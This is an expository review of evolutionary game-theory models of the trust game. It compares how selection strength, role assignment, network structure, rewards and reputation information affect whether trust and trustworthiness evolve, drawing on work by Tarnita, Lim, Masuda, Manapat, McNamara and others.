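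The trust game is not a random game, so these frequencies don't apply to it, but Wu and colleagues' explanation for the changes does. Under weak selection, a strategy's rank depends on the sum of its margins over all rivals, so large wins can make up for losses. Under strong selection, rank depends on which strategy wins each pairing, however narrowly. Full trust with no return, (1, 0), ranks first under weak selection because of a few large wins over generous rivals, while (0, 0) beats every strategy that sends anything. As selection strengthens, (1, 0) should therefore lose its lead, which is consistent with the low-trust peak in Lim's calculation at β = 0.05.

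Tarnita also warns that weak selection can hide effects that matter for the dynamics. Simulations with stronger selection avoid the problem but give up the exact formula. Rauwolf and Bryson, for example, use β = 20 with the imitation rule described earlier, so an individual whose average payoff is only 0.1 lower copies the other with 88% probability. They also combine both kinds of mutation: small random changes in every generation and an occasional jump to a completely new value.

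These results are all for well-mixed populations in which trustors know nothing about their partners. Tarnita finds that population structure lowers the multiplier needed for full trust, and that knowledge of reputations can make the most common strategy trustworthy. Lim finds high trust and high returns in two separate populations under unequal selection.

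## Roles, copying and networks

In a well-mixed population, whether each individual plays one role or both makes little difference. Investment dies out along nearly the same path either way, and Tarnita shows that two separate populations favour the same strategies as a single one when selection is weak and equally strong on both. Role assignment matters when selection is stronger on one role than on the other, or when individuals play with and copy only their neighbours. Models that differ in these respects give opposite results on whether trust can last.

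### Three ways to assign the roles

In the models of Kumar and colleagues and of Tarnita, everyone plays both roles, and an individual who copies somebody copies both their habit as trustor and their habit as trustee. Lim and Masuda defend this design on the grounds that the same firm may buy materials in one group and sell components in another, so its success depends on both roles, and that experimenters often have their subjects alternate too. Wang and colleagues accept that one person can be both trustor and trustee, but see no reason why the two habits should change together. A shopkeeper who sees a rival prosper by cheating customers can copy the cheating without copying how the rival treats suppliers.

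A different design makes the role part of the strategy. Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki (2018), in *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics*, let each of N players be a trustor, a trustworthy trustee or an untrustworthy trustee. Every trustor pays in one unit, and the trustees share the total equally. A trustworthy trustee gives back R₁ times what it received and keeps the same amount for itself. An untrustworthy one keeps R₂ times what it received and gives back nothing. If g is the share of trustees who are trustworthy, the net payoffs are:

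- trustor: R₁g − 1
- trustworthy trustee: R₁ × (number of trustors per trustee)
- untrustworthy trustee: R₂ × (number of trustors per trustee)

Abbass and colleagues require 1 < R₁ < R₂ < 2R₁. As in Kreps's game, a trustee therefore gains more by betraying trust, but betrayal lowers the total payoff. The group's total is highest when one player is a trustworthy trustee and all the others are trustors.

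The replicator dynamics lead to a different outcome. In an example with R₁ = 6 and R₂ = 8, values that Abbass and colleagues use, 90% of players start as trustors, 9% as trustworthy trustees and 1% as untrustworthy ones. A trustor gets back 5.4 units for each unit paid in, a gain of 4.4. But there are nine trustors for every trustee, so a trustworthy trustee earns 54 and an untrustworthy one 72. Many trustors therefore become trustees, even though trusting is very profitable. As untrustworthy trustees multiply, g falls until R₁g is below 1, and the remaining trustors then lose money and die out. Some trustworthy trustees remain, and more remain when R₁ and R₂ are low, because trustors then die out sooner. If there are no untrustworthy trustees at the start, the population instead settles at a mixture of trustors and trustworthy trustees, with 45% trustors in this example.

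Lim and Masuda (2023) raise two problems with this game in *To Trust or Not to Trust*. Trustors can't choose to keep their money, so a fall in their number doesn't mean that anybody has become less trusting. Trustors can also become trustees by imitation, so the population ends up with nobody left to invest. Wang and colleagues likewise question why a trustee should be able to become an investor just because investors are earning more. Abbass and colleagues argue that people do choose such roles in advance, for example by becoming financial advisers. That seems fair for occupations that are easy to enter. But as the example shows, much of the early decline in trustors comes from the high earnings of a scarce occupation and has little to do with betrayal.

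Lim and Masuda's alternative puts trustors and trustees in separate populations. Players interact only with the other population and copy only members of their own. Without further incentives, investment still dies out when both populations are well mixed, but the separation makes it possible to ask which side needs an incentive. In an example with five trustors and five trustees per group, a trustworthy trustee earns 60% of what an untrustworthy one would. If an institution pays trustworthy trustees a reward above 0.4 of one investment, all trustors end up investing and all trustees end up returning. With half that reward, and investments that simply add up, the share of trustors who invest and the share of trustees who are trustworthy cycle endlessly around 50% and 62.5%. Paying trustors to invest works much less well, because a payment larger than the investment makes all of them invest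 but every trustee then betrays them.

As Lim and Masuda noted in their later paper, a model with fixed roles leaves out the many people who switch between buying and selling. It also rules out any link between a person's trust and their trustworthiness. The experiment described earlier, in which people played both roles, found a weak link, so in humans the two are probably neither completely tied together nor completely independent.

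### Stronger selection on one side

Lim put trustors and trustees in separate populations to study what happens when they evolve under different conditions. Lim kept the multiplier of 3, the grid of 121 combinations of p and r, and the very rare mutations from the single-population calculation described earlier. Both populations follow the Moran process, with a fitness of 1 + β × payoff. The baseline has 50 trustors and 50 trustees, with a β of 0.05 for both.

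| Setting | Trustors | Trustees | Most common state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50, β = 0.05 | 50, β = 0.05 | No return | Low return |
| Stronger selection on trustors | 50, β = 0.05 | 50, β = 0.005 | Full trust, nearly full return | Middling trust and return |
| Few trustees | 250, β = 0.05 | 25, β = 0.05 | Several peaks, one at full trust with a middling to high return | Middling trust and return |

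When trustors and trustees had the same settings, the most common state had no return at any selection strength Lim tried, from 0.005 to 1.5. Making selection weaker on trustors than on trustees changed little, and pairing a small trustor population with a large trustee population lowered the average return.

An independent calculation from Lim's fixation probabilities shows why it matters which side is under stronger selection. If the other population's strategy stays fixed, a population of N individuals spends (f′/f)^(N−1) times as long at a strategy with fitness f′ as at one with fitness f. When trustors send everything, a trustee who keeps it all has a fitness of 1 + 3β, and one who returns it all has a fitness of 1. At β = 0.05, trustees spend about 940 times as long returning nothing as returning everything. At β = 0.005, they spend only about twice as long, so their return fraction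 drifts over nearly the whole range.

Trustors, still at β = 0.05, closely follow how much trustees return. When trustees return everything, trustors spend about 86 times as long sending everything as sending nothing. When trustees return nothing, trustors favour sending nothing by only about 11 to 1, because they lose one unit for each unit sent, whereas they gain two when trustees return everything. The peak at full trust and high return is therefore the sharper of the two. The populations still spend a good deal of time at low trust and low return, so the averages are only middling.

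Population size has a similar effect because, under weak selection, the outcome depends on the product of β and N. Lim found the highest trust and return when this product was large for trustors and below 1 for trustees. The result also held in simulations of 50 trustors and 10 trustees with corresponding differences in selection. Even when mutations were so frequent that the populations were uniform only 15% of the time, the strategy most individuals used at any moment was usually one of high trust and high return.

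Lim presents this as a way for trustworthiness to evolve without reputation, and therefore in animals that could not keep track of reputations. It works only because trustees barely respond to their own payoffs. Selection still favours lower returns, but drift among trustees is strong enough to overwhelm it, so high returns persist. It is doubtful that real trustees respond so weakly. A market with many customers and few sellers has the population sizes this requires, but each seller then deals with many customers and would usually have more at stake in how it treats them.

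### Networks in which everyone plays both roles

On a network, individuals play with their neighbours and also copy them, so similar individuals tend to end up next to each other. Tarnita sums up this clustering in a structure coefficient σ, which measures how much more an encounter between two users of the same strategy counts than an encounter between users of different ones. In a large well-mixed population σ is 1. Under weak selection, with rare mutations, a strategy is more common than average if

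½[1 + b − σ(b − 1)] + [σ(b − 1) − 1]p − br > 0

At σ = 1, this reduces to the earlier expression, 1 + (b − 2)p − br. The most common strategy sends everything if the coefficient of p is positive, which requires

b > 1 + 1/σ

The threshold is 2 in a well-mixed population, 1.5 on a network where everyone has three neighbours (σ = 2), and 1.33 on a ring (σ = 3). With b = 3 and σ = 2, a strategy is more common than average exactly when r < p. Clustering thus favours strategies that both send and return a lot over those that would return money but never send any.

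The coefficient of r remains −b whatever the network, so the most common strategy still returns nothing. When two individuals of the same kind meet, the money they send creates new wealth that stays within their kind, but returning money only moves it from one to the other. A cluster of trusting individuals who keep everything is therefore as rich as a cluster of those who return half, so clustering gives no advantage to those who return money.

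The value of σ also depends on how individuals copy. *Evolution of trust in structured populations* (Wang, 2023) gives the payoff corrections for a regular network under four copying rules. Using these corrections to compare two strategies gives σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1) when an individual with k neighbours always copies one of them, choosing successful neighbours more often. With three neighbours, σ is 2, as in Tarnita's example. But if an individual compares itself with one random neighbour and may keep its own strategy, σ is 1 and the network does not help trust. Kumar and colleagues used this second kind of rule. The weak-selection result points in the direction of what they found, but it is only a hint because their selection was strong.

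The study tested square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, on which everyone has the same number of neighbours, and two irregular networks of 500 individuals with an average of about ten contacts each. One irregular network was random, and the other was scale-free, meaning that a few individuals, the hubs, have very many contacts and most have few. On the lattices and the random network, trust died out, as it does in a well-mixed population. At x = 1 and r = 0.5, the share of individuals who would have reciprocated was only about five percentage points higher on the lattices than in a well-mixed population.

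On the scale-free network, the result depended on how individuals compared their success. If they divided their payoffs by their number of contacts, trust died out again. If they compared total payoffs, some trust survived, mainly when the investment was small. At x = 0.1, the approximate shares were:

| Package | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts and reciprocates | 15% | 2% |
| Trusts and betrays | 20% | 45% |
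| Doesn't trust, would reciprocate | 25% | 5% |
| Doesn't trust, would betray | just under 40% | 45% |

The 15% is the best result for trust combined with trustworthiness that Kumar and colleagues highlight, and it occurs where trustors cannot gain by trusting. With tripling, a trustor breaks even at a return fraction of 1/3, and here the fraction is 0.3. A trustor who sends 0.1 to a trustworthy trustee ends with 0.99, slightly less than the 1 from keeping everything.

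The hubs probably explain this. An individual with 50 contacts who keeps its stake earns about 25 from being the trustor in half of its games, while one with five contacts earns about 2.5. At x = 0.1, trusting or betraying changes the payoff from a single game by at most 0.3. Others therefore copy the hub mostly because it has many contacts, and its package spreads, whichever one it is. If packages spread by luck alone, each would average 25%. The figures for r = 0.3 are fairly close to that, with some selection against trust. This would also explain why the effect vanishes when individuals correct for the number of contacts, and why it is nearly absent at x = 1, where the choice of package matters much more.

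Kumar and colleagues liken copying based on total payoffs to the way people imitate the successful without asking what resources they started with. People surely do this, but such copying shows how a habit can spread from well-connected people even if its payoff is poor, so it is weak evidence that networks make trust worthwhile.

#### When betrayal destroys wealth

Networks play a much larger role in Lim and Masuda's later model, which also uses packages. Trust and trustworthiness can both evolve in it on a square lattice of 1,024 individuals and on a network with hubs. But its payoffs differ from those in the game of Kumar and colleagues. In the two-player form, an investor and a trustworthy trustee each gain some amount between 0 and 1. If the trustee is untrustworthy, the trustee gains 1 and the investor loses 1. Two trusting betrayers who meet therefore create nothing between them, while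 two trusting reciprocators create up to 2. Because a cluster of reciprocators is richer than a cluster of betrayers, clustering can favour reciprocators, which it cannot do in the game of Kumar and colleagues.

Lim and Masuda began some simulations by filling the best-connected quarter of the network with individuals who both invested and reciprocated, and this strategy ended up considerably more common. To their surprise, filling those positions with individuals who reciprocated but didn't invest helped the strategy about as much, and a mixture of the two types helped it most. When each additional investment in a group was worth more than the one before, trust evolved more easily on the lattice but less easily on the network with hubs.

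#### When individuals can change roles

In the three-strategy game of Abbass and colleagues, clustering can do harm because two trustors who meet have nobody to invest in, and two trustees have nobody to receive money from. Wang analysed a two-player version on regular networks under weak selection and found that trustors die out under all four copying rules once untrustworthy trustees are present.

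Even without untrustworthy trustees, networks reduce the share of trustors. With R₁ = 1.8, trustors make up 31% of a well-mixed population but only 12% of a network in which each individual has four neighbours and compares itself with one of them. Wang also reports that networks widen the range of stable mixtures of trustworthy and untrustworthy trustees, where "stable" means that trustors cannot re-enter. With R₂ = 2, trustors can return to a well-mixed population once more than 56% of trustees are trustworthy, compared with more than 89% on the network.

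Chica Serrano, Chiong and colleagues (2018), in *A Networked N-player Trust Game and its Evolutionary Dynamics*, simulated the game in groups of neighbours and found, more hopefully than Wang, that trust could survive on social networks even when many individuals were untrustworthy at the start. Trust did best on dense networks where individuals had similar numbers of contacts if betrayal was not very tempting, and on sparse networks with unequal numbers of contacts if it was. Larger groups may explain part of the difference from Wang, because a group of neighbours can contain both trustors and trustees even where most of them are alike. Wang's restriction to weak selection may also contribute.

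### Separate roles on a square lattice

Wang and colleagues placed trustors on the white squares of a chessboard and trustees on the black ones, so that individuals play only with the other role and copy only their own. Each individual plays with the four neighbours above, below, left and right, and copies from the four diagonal neighbours. An individual's payoff is its average over the four games. The copying rule and the noise (K = 0.1) are the same as those of Kumar and colleagues. The main simulations used lattices of 300 × 300 or 600 × 600 squares and ran for 10,000 rounds.

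Trust survived when the investment x was large and the return fraction was moderate. The lower limit was the break-even return 1/b, and the share of investing trustors was highest just above it:

| Multiplier b | Break-even return 1/b | Return fraction with the most investors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.105 |

With b = 3 and x = 1, trust died out at r = 0.2 and r = 0.6 but survived at r = 0.4, though it didn't take over. In that case, investing and trustworthiness first declined from a random starting arrangement, then recovered, and finally fluctuated, with all four types still present.

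#### How trust spreads in two steps

In this example, a straight border separates two regions. On the left, all trustors invest and all trustees return 40%, while on the right, no trustors invest and all trustees would betray. The payoffs were calculated independently from the model's rules, with b = 3 and x = 1.

Trustworthiness spreads across the border first. A trustworthy trustee at the edge has four neighbours, three of whom invest, and earns ¾ × 3 × 0.6 = 1.35 on average. The nearest untrustworthy trustee across the border has only one investing neighbour and earns ¼ × 3 = 0.75. It copies the trustworthy trustee, which earns more. Betrayal would earn more with the same partners, but the trustworthy trustee has more partners who invest.

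Trust spreads after trustworthiness does. Before the first step, an investing trustor at the border had three trustworthy partners and one untrustworthy one, so it earned ¾ × 3 × 0.4 = 0.9, less than the 1 that a trustor earns by keeping the stake. Once the trustee across the border has become trustworthy, all four partners return money and the trustor earns 1.2. Trustors on the other side then copy it because it earns more than they do. This moves the border, and the process can repeat.

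At r = 0.2 the second step fails, because even four trustworthy partners give an investor only 0.6. At r = 0.6 the first step is much weaker, because the trustworthy trustee at the edge earns 0.9 against the betrayer's 0.75. Wang and colleagues found that such trustees kept too little to start the process.

Zhang and colleagues add that a high return can also be bad for trust because it makes investors slower to stop investing after a betrayal, and trust lasts longest where they stop quickly. If one of an investor's four partners is a betrayer, the investor earns 9r/4, compared with 1 for trustors who keep their stake. When r is below 4/9, investing earns less than keeping the stake, so the investor soon stops and the betrayer loses income. Above 4/9, the investor still does better by investing, so it continues and the betrayer prospers. Nearby trustees then copy the betrayer, and investing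 stops only when none of them is trustworthy.

#### Why the two lattice results disagree

Kumar and colleagues found no lasting trust on a square lattice with the same payoffs and noise. Their most detailed example, r = 0.5, lies above the range in which trust does well on the chessboard. But they also tested return fractions about 0.05 apart, a few of which must have fallen between 1/3 and 4/9, so they would probably have noticed any effect there.

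Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the separation of roles, which is plausible because the two-step process requires trustworthiness to spread before trust. In a model with packages, an individual who copies a successful reciprocator also copies its habit of investing, and may then be surrounded by betrayers. Packages also let trustors copy neighbours who cheated them, whereas on the chessboard nobody copies a partner in the game.

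Two other differences may matter. Kumar and colleagues assigned roles at random in every game, which adds noise to comparisons of payoffs. They illustrate their lattice result with 1,600 individuals in a random starting arrangement. Wang and colleagues used at least 90,000 in their main simulations and usually started them in four solid blocks, to avoid losing a strategy early by chance. Their run from a random start on the largest lattice shows that blocks aren't necessary, but in a small population a strategy might not survive the initial decline.

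The results of Lim and Masuda show that packages don't always prevent trust on a lattice, even in a population of about 1,000. Packages may be an obstacle only when betrayal merely transfers money, as in the investment game. Testing this would require running both designs on the same lattice and changing one feature at a time, which none of these papers does.

### Rewards on the chessboard

The option to reward trustworthy trustees does not save trust in a well-mixed population, as shown earlier. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a different outcome on the chessboard, using a 300 × 300 lattice, a multiplier of 3 and full investment. A rewarding trustor pays an extra cost γ whether or not the trustee returns anything, and a trustee who returns money receives a reward worth v. (They write β for the reward, but this report uses β for selection strength.) The reward can be worth far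 more than it costs, as when it is a kind word at a difficult time.

A trustee facing a rewarding trustor does better by returning money if v > 3r, because returning it means giving up 3r. A rewarding trustor does better than one who keeps the stake if the trustee is trustworthy and 3r − γ > 1, which means r > 0.367 when γ = 0.1. In the simulations, rewarding trustors appeared only above r = 4/9, where ordinary investors can no longer survive alone. When Zhang and colleagues removed ordinary investors from the model, rewarding began at r = 0.367, so competition from these investors, who don't pay for rewards, must have raised the threshold.

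The most surprising results are for a return fraction of r = 0.6, where trust dies out without rewards. With γ = 0.1 and a reward of 2, every trustor ended up investing and rewarding. With a reward of 6, all trustors still invested, but many stopped rewarding, and only about 63% of trustees were trustworthy. With rewards above 6, some trustors stopped investing, and trust declined further as the reward grew.

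A larger reward can do worse partly because fewer of a trustee's neighbours need to offer it. Suppose all four of a trustee's partners invest and m of them offer a reward. The trustee averages 1.2 + vm/4 by returning money and 3 by betraying, so returning is better only if vm/4 is above 1.8. When v = 2, all four partners must offer the reward. A trustor who stops offering it therefore gives the surrounding trustees a reason to betray, and soon does worse as a result. When v = 6, two rewarding partners are enough, and the other two can avoid the cost and still receive their returns. Investors who don't reward then spread at the expense of those who do, until some trustees have too few rewarding partners and begin to betray.

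Lowering the cost of rewarding did not always increase trust either. At r = 0.5, rewarding can be profitable only if its cost, γ, is below 0.5, yet with sufficiently large rewards, rewarding was most common when γ was close to that limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when rewards are expensive, trustors who invest without rewarding spread so quickly that they trigger widespread betrayal, which wipes them out. The rewarding trustors then compete only with trustors who keep their stake, and win. This explanation is based on observing the simulations, not on a proof. Most of the results come from one run per setting, although ten repeated runs at r = 0.6 with a reward of 6 agreed closely.

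## Information about the trustee's past

In the models described so far, a trustor knows nothing about the trustee it meets. In a well-mixed population, a trustee that returns money therefore always earns less than if it had kept it. This changes if trustors can sometimes learn how a trustee has treated others. A trustee that returns money to one stranger can then attract investment from the next, even if no pair ever meets twice. Theorists call this indirect reciprocity, and several have worked out how much information is needed to sustain trust.

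### When trustors may know the return fraction

*Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust* (Manapat, Nowak and Rand, 2013) adds to the game a probability q that a trustor knows the trustee's return fraction before deciding. An informed trustor sends the whole stake if the return fraction is above the break-even level 1/b, and nothing otherwise. An uninformed trustor sends the whole stake with probability t, an evolving trait that measures blind trust.

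A trustee's average earnings per encounter then depend on which side of break-even its return lies:

- r at or below 1/b: (1 − q) · t · b(1 − r)
- r above 1/b: [q + (1 − q)t] · b(1 − r)

The next table gives these earnings for b = 3 when every uninformed trustor invests (t = 1).

| Return fraction | q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 2.40 | 1.92 | 1.20 |
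| 0.34 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Returning a larger share still lowers the trustee's earnings, except at 1/b (here one third), where informed trustors start to invest and earnings jump. The trustee should therefore return either nothing or slightly more than 1/b. A trustee that returns nothing loses the share q of transfers that informed trustors withhold, while one that returns a share r gives up that share of everything it receives. Returning money earns more if q is greater than r, and since r has to be at least 1/b, trustors must know the return with a probability above 1/b.

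Rauwolf and Bryson attribute the same threshold to Manapat and colleagues, and they confirmed it in their own simulations. With b = 3 and one trustee per trustor, blind trust began to fail when q dropped below about 0.3.

Below the threshold, the better option depends on how many uninformed trustors invest. Comparing the two formulas shows that returning slightly more than 1/b pays if

t < (b − 1)q/(1 − q)

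With b = 3 and q = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.5. If fewer than half of uninformed trustors invest, trustees do better by attracting the informed ones. Trustworthiness then spreads, which makes blind investment profitable, so t rises. Once t passes one half, there are enough blind trustors to exploit, so trustees stop returning money and t falls again. ProSocial World's *The Evolution of Trust* (2013), a summary by one of the paper's authors, describes the same cycle for an intermediate range of q. It adds that the population can seem to be at equilibrium while individuals keep changing their behaviour. When information is more common, everyone settles on trusting and returning money.

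#### Why the return stays so low

Even when trust is stable, the trustor gains almost nothing from it. If trustees return just over a third of a tripled stake of 1, trustors end up with slightly more than 1 and trustees with slightly less than 2, whereas an equal split would give each 1.5. Information protects trustors from losses but gives them no bargaining power, because an informed trustor accepts any return above 1/b and has nowhere else to invest.

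This is close to the average human return of about a third, but few trustees in the 1995 experiment were near that average. Most either kept practically everything or returned more than their partner had sent. The model also predicts that the return fraction falls as the multiplier rises, but experimental results on this are mixed.

Unlike the informed trustors in the model, people who know the return in advance often refuse profitable offers, according to Rauwolf and Bryson's account of experiments by Manapat and colleagues. If informed trustors demanded a return of d instead of 1/b, trustees would have to return d to get their money, and the same reasoning as before gives a threshold of q > d. A norm of equal shares would therefore need trustors to be informed at least half the time.

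#### How trust can start

When trustors have no information about a trustee's past, trustworthiness drifts if nobody invests and declines if anybody does. When some trustors are informed, a trustee who returns more than 1/b earns something from them even if no one trusts blindly. All other trustees then earn nothing, so selection favours trustworthiness.

The transition is harder where blind trust is common, because a trustee who moves from returning nothing to returning 10% loses money and still attracts no informed trustors. A population that evolves only by small steps therefore cannot get from a return of 0 to a return of 1/b. It needs either an occasional large mutation or a fall in blind trust, which lets returns below 1/b drift upwards without lowering trustees' payoffs.

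### The threshold under weak selection

Tarnita added the same kind of information to the weak-selection model described earlier. With enough information, the most common strategy sends everything and returns slightly more than 1/b, whereas without information the most common strategy never returns anything. Tarnita's condition is

q ≥ (σ + 1)/(b(2σ + 1))

where σ is the structure coefficient, which is 1 in a well-mixed population. There the condition reduces to q ≥ 2/(3b), or 22% when b = 3.

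This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For a return barely above break-even, Tarnita's exact inequality reduces to q > 1/(b + σ(b − 1)), so q must exceed 20% in the same population. When q is 22%, full trust combined with any return between 33.3% and about 36.4% is more common than full trust with no return.

Both figures are below the 33% that Manapat and colleagues' model requires, because under weak selection trustors send only about half their stake on average, which makes exploiting uninformed trustors less rewarding. Setting t = ½ in the inequality above gives q > 1/(2b − 1), which is again 20% at b = 3.

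Networks lower the threshold further:

| Population, b = 3 | σ | Sufficient q | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 1 | 22% | 20% |
| Three neighbours each | 2 | 20% | 14% |
| Ring | 3 | 19% | 11% |

Without information, clustering gave no advantage to trustees who returned money. When investors know a trustee's past, a return above 1/b leads other members of a cluster to invest, which creates new wealth inside it. With a multiplier of only 1.5, full trust is part of the winning strategy only if σ is at least 2. Tarnita calculates that 40% knowledge is then enough with three neighbours, and 38% on a ring.

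The winning return is still just above 1/b, because a trustee gives up more money with each extra percentage point it returns when trustors are informed. Informed trustors send their whole stake to a trustee above this threshold, while uninformed ones send about half, so the trustee has more money to return a share of.

### Choosing between trustees

A trustor with one possible partner can only accept or refuse. Rauwolf and Bryson gave each trustor k randomly chosen trustees and a probability q of knowing each one's return. The trustor invested with the known trustee with the highest return if that return was more than a third. Otherwise, it had a probability t of trusting one of the unknown trustees.

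With only one trustee to choose from (k = 1), trustees again returned barely more than 1/b. With two or more, average returns rose with both k and q. A trustor who knows that one trustee returns 40% and another 41% gives the whole investment to the second, so each trustee has a reason to outbid the other. When trustors knew every return, this competition forced trustees to return almost everything.

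Trustors also need to know less when they can choose between trustees. Rauwolf and Bryson found that blind trust is adaptive if the chance of knowing at least one trustee's return is above 1/b. With b = 3, the chance of knowing each trustee's return (q) must be above about 18% if there are two trustees, but only about 8% if there are five.

The trait t tended to fall when information became very common. Trustors who usually know a good trustee rarely face an unknown one, so t has little effect on their earnings and drifts. In such a population, t can be low even when nearly all trustors are investing, because they are relying on good information.

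#### Refusing a profitable offer

In a second set of simulations, Rauwolf and Bryson let trustors evolve a minimum acceptable return, d. With one trustee, trustors gained nothing by demanding more than a third. With several trustees and incomplete information, demands rose towards one half, and trustors earned more than when the minimum was fixed at a third. Trust, returns and demands all fluctuated. In a run with three trustees and q = 0.5, trust and returns were high on average but occasionally collapsed when trustees who returned little briefly prospered.

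When Rauwolf and Bryson fixed t at zero, so that no trustor would accept an unknown trustee, higher demands never improved trustors' earnings. Suppose the best of the known trustees returns 40% and the unknown ones return 60% on average. A trustor who accepts the known offer earns 1.2. One who refuses it earns 1.8 on average by trying an unknown trustee, but only 1 by keeping the stake. Refusing a stingy trustee can therefore look like costly punishment but be a good decision if the trustor is willing to try an unknown one.

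Rauwolf and Bryson instead emphasise that refusals put pressure on trustees to return more. They do, but one trustor among 500 can hardly change what trustees do, and any improvement also helps the other 499. The habit probably spreads because of the immediate gain from finding a better partner.

The results held with up to 15 trustees to choose from, with ten times as many individuals, and with multipliers of 2, 4 and 5, but not when selection was weak enough. People in a standard trust game have no other partner to turn to, so this explanation of why they refuse profitable offers works only if they are following a habit formed elsewhere.

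### When checking has a cost

The trustors in these models get their information without giving up any payoff and always act on it. McNamara and colleagues let trustors decide whether to get information. In their game, which is similar to Kreps's, each trustee has its own fixed probability of cooperating. A trustor can accept every trustee, refuse every trustee, or give up a small part of its payoff to see n of the trustee's past decisions and accept only if enough of them were cooperative.

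In one of their examples, both players get 0.56 if the trustor refuses and 0.77 if the trustor accepts and the trustee cooperates. A trustee who cheats gets 1 and leaves the trustor nothing. Looking at two of the trustee's past decisions lowers the trustor's payoff by 0.04. Suppose that some trustees always cooperate and the rest never do. Checking is then better than accepting everyone if more than 7% of trustees are cheats, because the trustor gains 0.56 for each cheat it avoids. It is better than refusing everyone if more than 19% are honest, because the trustor gains 0.21 for each honest trustee it finds.

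Checking a trustee's past is therefore worthwhile only if trustees differ. If nearly all are honest, trustors who accept everyone earn more than those who check, so they spread. They make cheating profitable, and as cheats multiply, checking becomes worthwhile again. If nearly all trustees are cheats, trustors earn more by refusing everyone than by looking for the few honest ones.

This feedback can keep two distinct kinds of trustee in the population. Suppose 48% of trustors accept everyone and 52% accept only trustees who cooperated in both observed decisions. The payoffs above then give an average of about 0.77 to a trustee who never cooperates and the same to one who always does, but only 0.76 to one who cooperates half the time. The half-hearted trustee passes the check only a quarter of the time and also earns less from trustors who would have accepted anyone. (Some trustors refuse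 everybody, but they pay all trustees the same and do not affect the comparison.)

If trustors can see only one past decision, a trustee who cooperates half the time looks trustworthy half the time, so intermediate levels of cooperation are no longer at a disadvantage. Accordingly, McNamara and colleagues found two separate types only when trustors could see two or more decisions (n ≥ 2). The mixture of types was stable in some cases and cycled in others, much as in the model of Manapat and colleagues. They sampled 100,000 combinations of payoffs, costs and mutation rates for each n from 2 to 4. Unstable outcomes and outcomes with two types became more common as n increased.

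The trustees in the 1995 experiment were divided, which fits a population with two lasting types better than one in which everyone returns just over a third. McNamara and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could explain consistent differences between people. The 1995 data can't confirm this, because each trustee decided only once, and people who change their behaviour from day to day would produce the same spread.

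### Good and bad labels in a market

Buyers in an online market often pay a seller they will never deal with again. *Coevolution of Trustful Buyers and Cooperative Sellers in the Trust Game* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2012) models this with separate populations of buyers (the trustors) and sellers (the trustees). If a seller ships the goods, each side gains h, a number between 0 and 1. If the seller cheats, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. Without a purchase, both get 0.

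Each seller carries a public label, good or bad, which the buyer can change with each purchase. Buyers come in four types: those who buy from everyone, those who buy only from good sellers, those who buy only from bad sellers, and those who never buy. They occasionally do the opposite of what their type prescribes, with probability e, and give the wrong label with probability m. A share θ of buyers rate sellers on their conduct, while the rest intend to label every seller good.

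The only stable state with trade has both buyers who buy from everyone and buyers who follow the labels. If there are no errors and every buyer rates sellers, an honest seller sells to both kinds and earns h per sale. A cheat earns 1 per sale but sells only to buyers who ignore the labels. Honest sellers and cheats earn the same when the share of buyers who ignore the labels is h. If h = 0.8, 20% of buyers need to follow the labels. This rises to about 22% when the error rate e is 10%.

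Trade can be stable only if it is valuable enough. Let c be the chance that a cheated buyer leaves a bad label, which is θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)m. The condition that Masuda and Nakamura derive is then

h > [m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e] / [c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e]

If all buyers rate accurately, this condition reduces to h > e/(1 − e), or h > 0.11 when e is 10%. If none rate sellers on their conduct, the right-hand side is 1 and trade is never stable. With e at 10% and m at 2%, trade needs 60% of buyers to rate sellers when h = 0.2, but only 3.8% when h = 0.8.

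Fewer sellers are honest when fewer buyers rate them. In the stable state, the share of honest sellers is c/(c + m), where c is the share of buyers who rate. With m at 2%, 98% of sellers are honest if all buyers rate, and about 83% are if only a tenth do.

#### Why a market can stay shut

A state in which all sellers cheat and nobody buys is also stable in this model, whatever the value of h. In simulations with the replicator dynamics, the starting mixture determined which state the market reached. More starting mixtures led to trade when h or θ was larger, and there was no sign of cycles.

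This seems to contradict the model of Manapat and colleagues, where information lets trust arise in a population that has none. But their informed trustors automatically invest with a trustworthy trustee, whereas in Masuda and Nakamura's model, following labels is a strategy that has to spread. When all sellers cheat, a seller can get a good label only by mistake or from a buyer who doesn't rate, so buyers who rely on good labels lose money. Information may therefore be much better at preserving trust than at creating it, at least where people must first learn that the information is worth using.

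#### An advantage of the trust game

Earlier research on indirect reciprocity mostly used a donation game, in which one player can give up some of their payoff to help another. Simple labels work poorly in that game because someone who refuses to help a person with a bad label gets a bad label too, so enforcing the norm hurts the enforcer. Masuda and Nakamura's model avoids this problem because only sellers have labels. A buyer who refuses to buy from a seller with a bad label loses no reputation and avoids a likely loss.

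McNamara and colleagues similarly note that a trustor in their model gains directly from judging the trustee correctly, so its use of the information needs no further explanation. This makes the trust game one of the easier settings for reputation to work in, and the low thresholds in these models may not apply in situations where both sides can cheat.

### Late, false and missing records

One objection to the models of Manapat and colleagues and of Tarnita is that they assume an informed trustor knows the trustee's true return and pays nothing to learn it. Real records may be out of date, wrong or expensive to check, and creating them takes effort.

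Manapat and Rand (2012), in *Delayed and Inconsistent Information and the Evolution of Trust*, tested the first two problems. In one version, information was delayed, so a trustor might rely on a trustee's old behaviour after it had changed. In another, trustors had memories and could hold conflicting information about the same trustee. Trust and trustworthiness persisted in both versions with only moderate levels of information.

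The basic model gives a rough idea of what errors cost. Suppose a share e of the reports that informed trustors receive are wrong, so that a cheat looks trustworthy or a trustworthy trustee looks like a cheat. If uninformed trustors all invest, returning money then pays when

q > 1/(b(1 − 2e) + e)

With b = 3, trustors need information 33%, 40% and 50% of the time when the error rate is 0, 10% and 20%, respectively. If the error rate is above 40%, no amount of information is enough. This calculation is independent of Manapat and Rand's simulations, but both indicate that trust can persist despite a fair number of mistakes.

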